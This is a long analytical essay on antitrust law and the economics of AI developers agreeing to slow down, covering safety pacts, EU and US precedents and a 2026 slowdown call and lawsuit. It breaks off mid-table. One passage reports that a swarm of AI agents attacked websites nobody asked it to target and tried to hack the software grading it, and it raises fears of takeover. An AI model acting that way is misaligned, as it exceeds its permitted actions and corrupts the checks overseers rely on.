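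The calculation is the same if the pact is about safety. Suppose five developers agree to test every new model for three months before releasing it, and customers move quickly to the best model available. A developer that skips the tests wins most of the customers until the others notice and drop the tests too. Each developer again compares keeping a fifth of the market permanently with winning nearly all of it briefly. If two of the five merged, leaving four equal firms, the required δ would fall from 0.8 to 0.75 for both a price cartel and a safety pact. An authority that blocks mergers because they make collusion easier therefore also makes safety pacts harder to keep.

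Customers benefit when a cartel collapses, but the collapse of a safety pact leaves the public with untested models. Honest members of a safety pact may therefore hesitate to carry out the threat that holds it together. A contract with penalties would avoid this difficulty, but Article 101 TFEU voids prohibited agreements, so no court would enforce it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an antitrust waiver as part of a call for a slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

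Laboratory experiments support the idea that the number of competitors matters, and suggest that collusion becomes difficult with as few as four. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), participants played firms that chose how much to produce without talking to each other. Some pairs colluded, but groups of four or five did not. AI developers can talk, which should help them coordinate, but they also have far more to gain by cheating than students in a laboratory.

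### Hidden cheating and rivals outside the pact

A "period" in this game is the time it takes the other firms to discover cheating and respond. If firms discount the future by 10% a year, a pact between two survives even when detection takes seven years, while a pact among five fails if it takes more than about two years and four months. Even two years is long enough for a developer to do a lot in secret. For example, it can skip tests on a model that only its own engineers use, and outsiders would not see a release.

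Rivals may also suspect cheating where there is none. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses firms that see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when demand is weak. In equilibrium no one cheats, but the firms must still start a price war after every sharp fall, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. Developers would have the same difficulty interpreting a rival's sudden leap in performance, which might come from skipped tests or from a better algorithm. Inspectors with access to each laboratory could tell which it was, so a safety pact probably depends more on verification than on goodwill.

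A pact is also weaker if developers expect the race to end soon, because the winner need not fear punishment for breaking it. If firms discount by 10% a year and also see a 30% chance each year that someone takes an unassailable lead, their effective discount factor δ falls to about 0.64. That is still high enough to sustain a pact between two developers, but not among five.

Companies that never signed a pact can also undermine it. If they take 12% of the members' remaining profit every year, a five-firm pact with the same 10% discounting is at its breaking point, although a two-firm pact could bear a loss of about 45%. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, Anthropic has made a similar point about safety, warning that slowing down could make the world more dangerous if it gave the most reckless developers time to close the gap. Chinese developers, whose open models trail the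 leaders by some months, are the obvious candidates to catch up. They would still be behind in the first months of a pause, so a short pact is much less exposed to them than a long one.

Price cartels have also been hard to sustain. Levenstein and Suslow's review of studies of many industries, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that cartels last about five years on average, although many collapse within a year and some survive for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but new entrants and changing market conditions were bigger problems. Market conditions in AI change faster than in almost any industry that has had a cartel.

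### What developers have promised about their rivals

Developers' safety policies show how much attention they pay to one another. The oldest and most cooperative clause is in OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018. Felstead quotes the charter, in which OpenAI says it is worried about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It says it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, and it does not appear to have applied the clause to anyone.

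Newer clauses mostly allow a company to become less strict when its rivals are less strict. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, some measures are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

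The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the danger and press the American government for regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and gave up its promise not to train more capable models until its safeguards were adequate. According to *Time*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), it now promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

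A developer that can be careful only while it leads is much like the leading team in the race model when capabilities are public, because how safe it is depends on how far ahead it is. Lawfare quotes the company as saying, to the same effect, that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the deliberation that is now missing.

The claim that one more careless developer adds little risk is sound for some dangers but weak for others. Someone who wants help with a bioweapon will use whichever model refuses least, so a second unguarded model adds little risk. But each developer adds its own risk of losing control of a system. If two developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

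These clauses are good evidence that developers expect rivalry to affect their caution. They are weaker evidence that it already has, because they allow developers to relax but don't show that any have done so. The Anthropic revision is different because the company dropped a commitment and named competition as a reason.

### Evidence from other industries

The largest literature on competition and risk is about banking. The older theory holds that competition makes banks reckless, because a bank with a protected market has a valuable business to lose and avoids risking it. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) found that American banks took more risks as new competition eroded the value of their business. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) countered that a bank without competitors charges borrowers higher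 interest, which pushes them into riskier projects.

The data don't settle whether competition makes banks more or less stable. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with more concentrated banking had fewer crises, but so did countries with fewer legal barriers to competition, which suggests that concentration is a poor measure of how hard banks compete. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection in either direction. Results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability. Banks also face capital rules and supervision that limit how much risk they can take, while frontier AI developers face much less of either.

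Scientific races are a closer comparison, because the first to finish takes most of the credit. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* examines structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database with objective measures of quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them sooner but did them less well. The effect was smaller among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. These findings fit the race model, although the harm was lower-quality protein structures rather than a disaster.

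Competition can also corrupt inspectors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. If AI developers choose and pay their own outside testers, those testers will also be tempted to go easy on them to keep their business, and having many testers could be worse than having few.

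The most useful evidence comes from English hospitals, because the same health service tried competition under two sets of rules. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care, and little information on quality was available. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that where competition was stronger, waiting times, which everyone could see, fell, but deaths after heart attacks rose. In 2006, the government gave patients a choice of hospital, with fixed prices and better information. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that deaths then fell where there was more competition, and that costs did not rise.

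AI companies seem to compete on what buyers can see, such as price, speed and benchmark scores. Buyers mostly cannot see how a model behaves in a rare dangerous situation, or how long its developer spent looking for such behaviour. If developers published comparable safety results, the race would continue, but a careful developer could use its results to attract buyers.

### The case for more rivals

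Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, defended competition on safety grounds at Fordham University's annual antitrust conference in New York on 17 September 2026. Law360 headlined its report *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* and said she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In an extract published by the Commission, Ribera calls antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open" and says her priority has been to stop large technology companies from extending their old dominance into AI.

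Her other speeches that year show what she fears from a closed market. In June she said that "mega-powerful companies" were using AI to entrench their influence, and questioned what this did to democracy, according to MLex (2026). She also cited American moves to block access to an Anthropic product as a reason for Europe to have its own technology. But she does not treat competition as a substitute for safety rules. Three days before the New York speech, she said that regulation would help identify quickly where problems with AI might arise, as reported in laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026).

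She spoke a day after Commission president Ursula von der Leyen offered to bring the laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The two positions are compatible if the authorities set the pace and the companies continue to compete within it, but they conflict if the companies set the pace themselves.

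Good arguments support Ribera's position. Rivals have both the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour in a pilot. Felstead argues that such cross-testing avoids blind spots specific to one laboratory, and a monopolist would have nobody equally skilled to do it. Government institutes can test models too, but they need experts who know what a frontier system can do, and who are easier to recruit when several companies train them.

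Users and employees can also leave a company that treats them badly. A researcher who thinks a laboratory is reckless can move to another frontier developer and take the complaint there. This matters because staff have been among the main sources of public knowledge about safety lapses, including Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

The strongest argument for having several AI developers may be that no single company's mistake or ambition decides everything. One dominant developer could impose its political views on a billion users or refuse service to a government it disliked, which five developers could hardly do together. Having several developers also limits the reach of less obvious errors. A flaw in one company's assistant affects that company's users, and other assistants may not have it, although developers who use similar methods and data will share some flaws.

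Having several developers protects only against harm that the others can limit or repair. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of making a catastrophic and irreversible mistake, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one developer, 19% with two and 41% with five. Adding rivals makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does. Four careful competitors therefore don't help much when one failure is enough to cause the disaster, as with an engineered pandemic, but they help a great deal when the danger is that a single company gains too much power.

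## Earlier agreements between rivals to limit a technology

If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, all developers have reason to agree to be careful. However, agreeing to build more slowly also means agreeing not to compete. Competition authorities have examined agreements among carmakers, appliance makers and engineers that limited a product or how they sold it, and approved only the appliance makers' agreement.

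### Carmakers that agreed to clean no better than the law required

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A carmaker can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a bigger AdBlue tank or more frequent refills.

On 25 June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to fit their cars in Europe with small AdBlue tanks that held enough for 10,000 km. They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km, so the tank would hold 8 to 10 litres. According to the European Commission's official summary of the case, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the companies knew that more AdBlue could clean the exhaust beyond the legal standard in some driving conditions, and signalled to one another that none of them would aim to exceed the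 standard. But the tanks they fitted were much larger than those they had discussed, and in October 2014 they gave up on a common size.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit technical development. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. Article 101 TFEU gives examples of forbidden agreements, including those that limit or control "technical development". The Commission decided that this agreement restricted competition by object, so it did not have to prove any effect. Cartel cases usually concern prices, customers or quantities. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* describes this as the first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, and the Commission cut every fine by 20% because it had never punished such a cartel before. All three companies admitted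 the infringement and settled, so the Commission did not have to defend its reasoning in a contested case.

On the same day, the Commission's competition department wrote to the carmakers about the rest of their joint work, most of which it saw no reason to pursue. In the letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021), the department accepted their joint development of dosing software because each company still had to adapt it to its own models. The carmakers could standardise the filler neck so that drivers could use any bottle or pump, and could set minimum quality requirements for parts because each company remained free to demand more. They could also prepare a common position on future emission laws, provided they did not use it to coordinate their conduct on the market.

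AI developers can take some comfort from this letter. Shared testing software, a common format for incident reports, joint lobbying for a safety law and a minimum standard that every developer may exceed all resemble the cooperation that the department accepted. An agreement not to exceed a certain pace of development looks more like the agreement on the small tank.

### Washing-machine makers that won an exemption

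In September 1997 most European makers of washing machines agreed to stop producing and importing the least efficient ones. They would drop machines rated E, F or G on the EU's A-to-G energy label after 1997 and those rated D after 1999, with a few exceptions. The companies had about 90% of the market at first and 95% later. The Commission approved the agreement until the end of 2001 at the request of their trade association, CECED. The decision is dated 24 January 1999 in the Official Journal, but the Commission announced it in February 2000.

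The Commission found that this agreement also restricted competition by object. It would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models made in 1995, and companies that already focused on efficient machines could be sure that the others would stop offering cheaper, inefficient ones. Some manufacturers had begun dropping such models in 1996, before anyone signed, because they felt bound by the spirit of the talks. The Commission considered even these early withdrawals at least a concerted practice, which Article 101 treats like an agreement.

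But Article 101(3) exempts a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the Spanish text of the decision, explains how this agreement met them.

The agreement had to bring gains, and new machines would use at least 15% to 20% less energy. At the earlier pace, a 20% improvement would have taken eight years instead of four.

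Consumers had to receive a fair share of these gains. Buyers would pay more for a machine but recover the difference from lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. The Commission also estimated the monetary value of the pollution avoided, using €41 to €61 per tonne for carbon dioxide, for example, and concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It thought these benefits would give users a fair share even if individual buyers saved nothing.

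The restrictions had to be indispensable, so the Commission considered three milder measures: an industry-wide average target, information campaigns and the EU's ecolabel. An average target alone would have let powerful retailers keep ordering inefficient machines. Information campaigns would not have been enough because buyers do not take into account the pollution that other people suffer. The ecolabel rewards the best products but does not remove the worst from the market.

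Finally, the agreement must not eliminate competition. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and technical features, all of them had access to the necessary technology, and companies outside the agreement could still sell machines of any class. The Commission later accepted similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters, according to European Sources Online.

The washing-machine makers agreed on a minimum standard for their products, while the carmakers agreed on a maximum. A pause in AI development would include both kinds of limit, because it would set a minimum time for testing and a maximum speed for progress.

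### Smog and dangerous buildings in American law

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Since the 1950s the companies had pooled their research on exhaust fumes and shared the resulting patents. The government alleged that they had also agreed to install pollution controls only on a common date, so that no company gained by being first. By its account, they were already fitting one device to cars in California but delayed it in the rest of the country for a year longer than necessary. In 1964 they told California officials that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, the companies had theirs ready for the 1966 models.

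The case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, never went to trial. In a settlement that a court approved in October 1969, the companies admitted nothing but promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls and to license their patents without royalties. The settlement also restricted the joint statements they could make to regulators about emission standards. No judge ruled on the allegations, so the case is a weak precedent, but it is a useful warning. The cooperation had looked like a public service, and outsiders showed that the companies' joint claim about what was technically possible was false. If the leading AI developers jointly told a regulator that some safeguard was impossible, few people outside those companies could contradict them.

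In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a society whose code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and careless work, which would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that under the rule of reason, the only question is whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

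In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. AI developers who defended a joint pause by saying that their race is dangerous would be making the same kind of argument. The Court left room for rules that help competition work. An agreement to publish comparable safety results could qualify, since customers could then choose the safer product, but a joint pause is hard to describe as helping competition.

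The legal risk also depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead examines *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which every developer stops work on similar models when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company stops only because of public pressure, it makes no agreement and takes little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court may treat it as a limit on output and apply the per se rule. If each company instead signs with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails, Felstead thinks they could argue for the rule of reason.

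### A 90-day wait under Article 101

European law is more open to a defence based on safety because Article 101(3) can exempt even an agreement that restricts competition by object. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua and the policy researcher Haydn Belfield applied it to fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies. One was OpenAI's promise in its charter to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence first.

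Suppose four developers that together have most of the European market agree to wait 90 days after finishing a model before using it to build the next one. During the wait they test the model and may sell it. An independent office receives their reports and tells the other developers only whether somebody has broken the rule. If each generation normally takes six months and no useful work on the next one can begin during the wait, the cycle grows to nine months, and there are fewer than three new generations in two years instead of four. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, a model that arrives 90 days late has a time horizon about 43% shorter than one that could have been available by then. The real delay would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models.

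An informal understanding between the four would count as an agreement under Article 101 even if they signed nothing. Hua and Belfield warn that public announcements can also count if companies use them to reach a common understanding. A developer may still adapt to what its rivals do, as long as it makes its decisions independently.

The car emissions decision suggests that the wait restricts competition by object, because the four developers limit technical development and each learns that the others will not pull ahead. The developers could answer that they restrict only one use of a model, for a short time and for safety reasons. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give them some support. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*, officials have to examine an agreement's effects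 if its main object is a sustainability goal and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it is harmful by nature. But the same guidelines condemn agreements to limit technology to the legal minimum, and it is uncertain whether AI safety counts as sustainability.

The developers might also cite *Wouters* (2002), in which the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The Court held that the rule fell outside Article 101 because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. In December 2023, however, it decided that this reasoning does not cover restrictions by object. The four would therefore be wise to prepare a defence under Article 101(3), where they carry the burden of proof.

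The developers can argue that a 90-day wait lets testers find faults that a hurried developer would miss, and that a model which helps to build its successor could pass those faults on. The Commission could reply that a delay does not by itself make a model safer, since a company might spend the 90 days on marketing. According to Hua and Belfield, the developers would also need evidence that racing makes AI less safe, whereas competition lawyers usually assume that racing produces better products. The theory and the evidence from other industries partly support the developers, but neither measures what 90 days would achieve.

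Whether consumers get a fair share depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the wait costs European users €2 billion a year in delayed improvements, and the accident it aims to prevent would cost Europe €1 trillion. The benefit would match the cost if the wait lowered the yearly chance of that accident by 0.2 percentage points. The washing-machine makers could estimate their savings from electricity use, but nobody can measure a 0.2-point change in the risk of something that has never happened. The developers' best reply is that the Commission also relied on estimates when it put a monetary value on pollution. Another objection is that AI users would pay for a benefit that goes to everybody. The developers have a good answer to this, because an engineered pandemic would harm nearly all their European users.

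To show that the wait is indispensable, the four would argue that none of them dares to slow down alone. This is plausible, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for weakening its own policy. But the Commission would ask about milder measures, such as outside audits, shared incident reports or published test results. The appliance case helps the developers argue that publishing test results would not be enough, because customers who ignored pollution that affected other people will probably also ignore the risk of cyberattacks on other people.

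The fixed length of the wait is harder to defend. A developer that learned to test a model properly in 30 days would gain nothing from it. The agreement would therefore weaken the incentive to improve testing, much as the smog agreement allegedly weakened the incentive to clean exhausts. A wait that ended when a model passed agreed tests would be less restrictive, though the developers could reply that a fixed period is easier to verify and harder to cheat.

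The agreement also has a gap. If the four companies sell their new models during the wait, a fifth company can use one to build its own next model. Closing this gap would mean delaying sales too, which would hurt customers much more.

On the last condition, Hua and Belfield describe a catch-22. The more rivals stay outside an agreement, the more likely it is to be lawful, but the less it slows the race. They advise leaving enough credible competitors outside to satisfy the law. The appliance case suggests that the problem is less severe than it sounds, since the Commission exempted companies with 95% of the market because they still competed in other ways. The four developers would still compete on price, reliability and service, and in selling their existing models. The Commission could object that new capabilities matter far more to AI companies than energy efficiency did to makers of washing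 machines. But a 90-day delay does not end competition over new capabilities, and the condition forbids only eliminating competition.

The developers would therefore probably fail on the evidence of gains and on the fixed length of the wait. They would improve their chances by setting an expiry date, admitting any developer that wants to join, tying the wait to test results and sharing the testing work. Hua and Belfield note that cost savings from combining different skills are easier to prove than improvements in safety. The Commission's regulation on joint research would probably not help, because a promise to hold off on research is not joint research.

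### If a law requires the wait

Article 101 would not apply to the 90-day wait if an EU regulation required it, because the article covers only what companies decide for themselves. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that it does not apply if a law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition. Felstead reaches the same conclusion for American law. A statutory wait would also avoid the catch-22, because lawmakers can bind every developer that sells in Europe instead of leaving some free to race.

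Government permission to cooperate would protect AI developers less than a legal requirement to do so. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters argued that a US statute exempted their export cartel from antitrust law. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applied because the statute allowed the cartel but did not require it. An American waiver like the one Anthropic's chief executive requested in 2026 would therefore not protect an agreement that affected European customers.

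The law would also have to set the important terms, such as the length of the wait and what counts as building the next model. If it left the developers to agree on these, the decisions would again be their own. The developers also could not agree to test no more thoroughly than the law demands, because that would repeat the carmakers' offence. They could lobby for the law together, as the Commission's letter to the carmakers allows. The main drawback is that legislation takes time. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

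### Asking Brussels in advance

The washing-machine makers could ask for approval because a 1962 regulation let companies notify their agreements to the Commission, which alone could exempt them. They waited more than two years for an answer. The Commission received far more notifications than it could handle, many about harmless agreements, while secret cartels sent none. Regulation 1/2003 abolished the system from May 2004. Companies now judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions, which national authorities and courts can also apply. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant.

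Companies can still ask the Commission for a guidance letter, an informal opinion on new or unresolved questions. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) relaxed the rules for these letters. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) objects that meeting the strict criteria only gives companies the right to apply. A 90-day wait would easily count as a new question. But the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, so the developers would need a fairly detailed draft, and a favourable letter would not bind a court if a rival sued them. The Commission can act quickly if it wants to, as it did in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it sent a comfort letter to makers of generic medicines who wanted to cooperate against hospital shortages.

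The stronger instrument is a finding of inapplicability under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, a formal decision that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. National authorities and courts may not contradict it. Companies cannot apply for one, because the Commission acts on its own initiative, in exceptional cases and in the public interest. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance on questions of competition* (2022) reported that the Commission had apparently never adopted one. An agreement to slow down frontier AI would be a reasonable first case, since fear of lawsuits could deter developers even from a pact the Commission privately welcomed.

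### The safe harbour for sustainability

The 2023 guidelines contain a soft safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the Commission expects no harm to competition. It covers only sustainability standards, such as a common rule on recycled packaging. All competitors must be able to take part in setting the standard, and nobody may force outsiders to follow it. Members must be free to adopt stricter rules. They must share no more sensitive information than necessary and give everyone fair access to the result. The standard must also either cause no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or involve companies that together hold at most 20% of the market.

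The Commission wrote these rules to support its climate and environmental policy, after companies had said that competition law discouraged green agreements. It limited the safe harbour to standards, which are usually open and which officials know how to assess. Colangelo (2024) finds that the Commission took a broader view of benefits but otherwise cautiously kept to its traditional approach. It had reason to be careful, because more cartels would claim a safe harbour if every good cause had one. In 2011 it fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for a price cartel that had grown out of an industry plan to make detergents greener.

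The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so AI developers could try to argue that it covers safety. They would still have trouble with the market-share condition. Conventus Law notes that green standards also tend to exceed 20%, because wider participation brings larger benefits. A safety pact would achieve little without the leading developers. The four would therefore have to show that their wait did not significantly reduce quality, even though it is meant to delay better models. A common standard for safety tests, without a wait, would be much more likely to meet the conditions.

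## The 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of four frontier AI developers publicly supported slowing AI down. As far as outsiders know, they signed no agreement like the 90-day wait discussed above. Within a week, some of the developers' customers had sued, alleging an agreement to slow down, and American officials had publicly opposed an antitrust exemption for the developers. The dispute depends mostly on American law, under which safety is a poor defence for an agreement between competitors.

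### From a conditional offer to proposed legislation

In mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the essay ended with a conditional offer, saying that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The offer did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, since nobody yet had a way to verify compliance.

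On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories included senior staff of several leading laboratories, who described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

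Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's title on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the website Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

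Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR's, the same kind of access as its own employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei conceded that some coordination between developers was legally difficult, and he asked the American government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

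OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, publicly agreed with him the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

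The government's response was negative. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, saying it would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. The administration also dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei's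 essay asked for a narrow one, so the companies may have sought more in private than he did in public.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These commitments cover each company's own controls and do not set a common pace.

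In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and let the government block risky training. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the institute's offer of a temporary pause no longer looks like company policy, although slowing down still does.

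### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

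The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They argue that the companies made their agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver showed he knew coordination was legally risky, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without one. The first inference is weak, since a company that asks for permission may well be waiting for it. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait is more useful to the plaintiffs, though how useful depends on what OpenAI was about to begin.

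The best precedent for the plaintiffs may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors did so in several cities. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others and took part in it. Amodei's essay was also an open invitation that stated its purpose, and each rival could see how the others replied.

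But the distributors had carried out a definite plan, while it is hard to say what the AI companies agreed to do. No one has published a speed limit, a start date or a test that all four accepted, and Amodei said limits on pace would need government support. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible. Similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and endorsing an essay is weaker evidence than that. Lehane's several weeks of joint work are most likely to interest a judge, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the work covered the pace of development.

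The companies also have a defence for much of what they said. American courts have held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would restrict competition, so a joint call for regulation or for an exemption is lawful. The plaintiffs accept this, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their complaint, according to Huamani, is that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint.

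The plaintiffs' claim of harm is also weak. They argue that a subscription is worth less if rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. The logic is sound, but subscribers have to show a loss, and METR was still reporting rapid progress two months after the alleged pact. Any slowdown the pact caused is not yet visible. The ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft had the same difficulty showing a loss. The request for an injunction is stronger because it requires only a threatened loss.

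Suppose the class had 10 million members paying $20 a month, and a jury found that the slowdown had made the service worth 5% less. The loss would be $120 million a year, or $360 million after trebling. Under American law, each conspirator would be liable for the whole sum and could not recover a share from the others. Even so, these companies could afford to pay. They probably have more reason to fear the pretrial stage, when plaintiffs could demand internal documents, and later suits by business customers, who spend far more than individual subscribers.

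The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. That is a reason to prefer public rules and might persuade a legislator, but it does little to prove that subscribers lost money.

### Four versions of a pause

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, shows how much the design of a pause matters. Suppose developer A tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Developer A stops work on the model and notifies developers B and C, who stop work on similar models even though theirs have not failed a test. Researchers then study the dangerous ability and look for a safeguard, and all three developers resume once their models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe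 four versions, which differ in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who can make a developer stop | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
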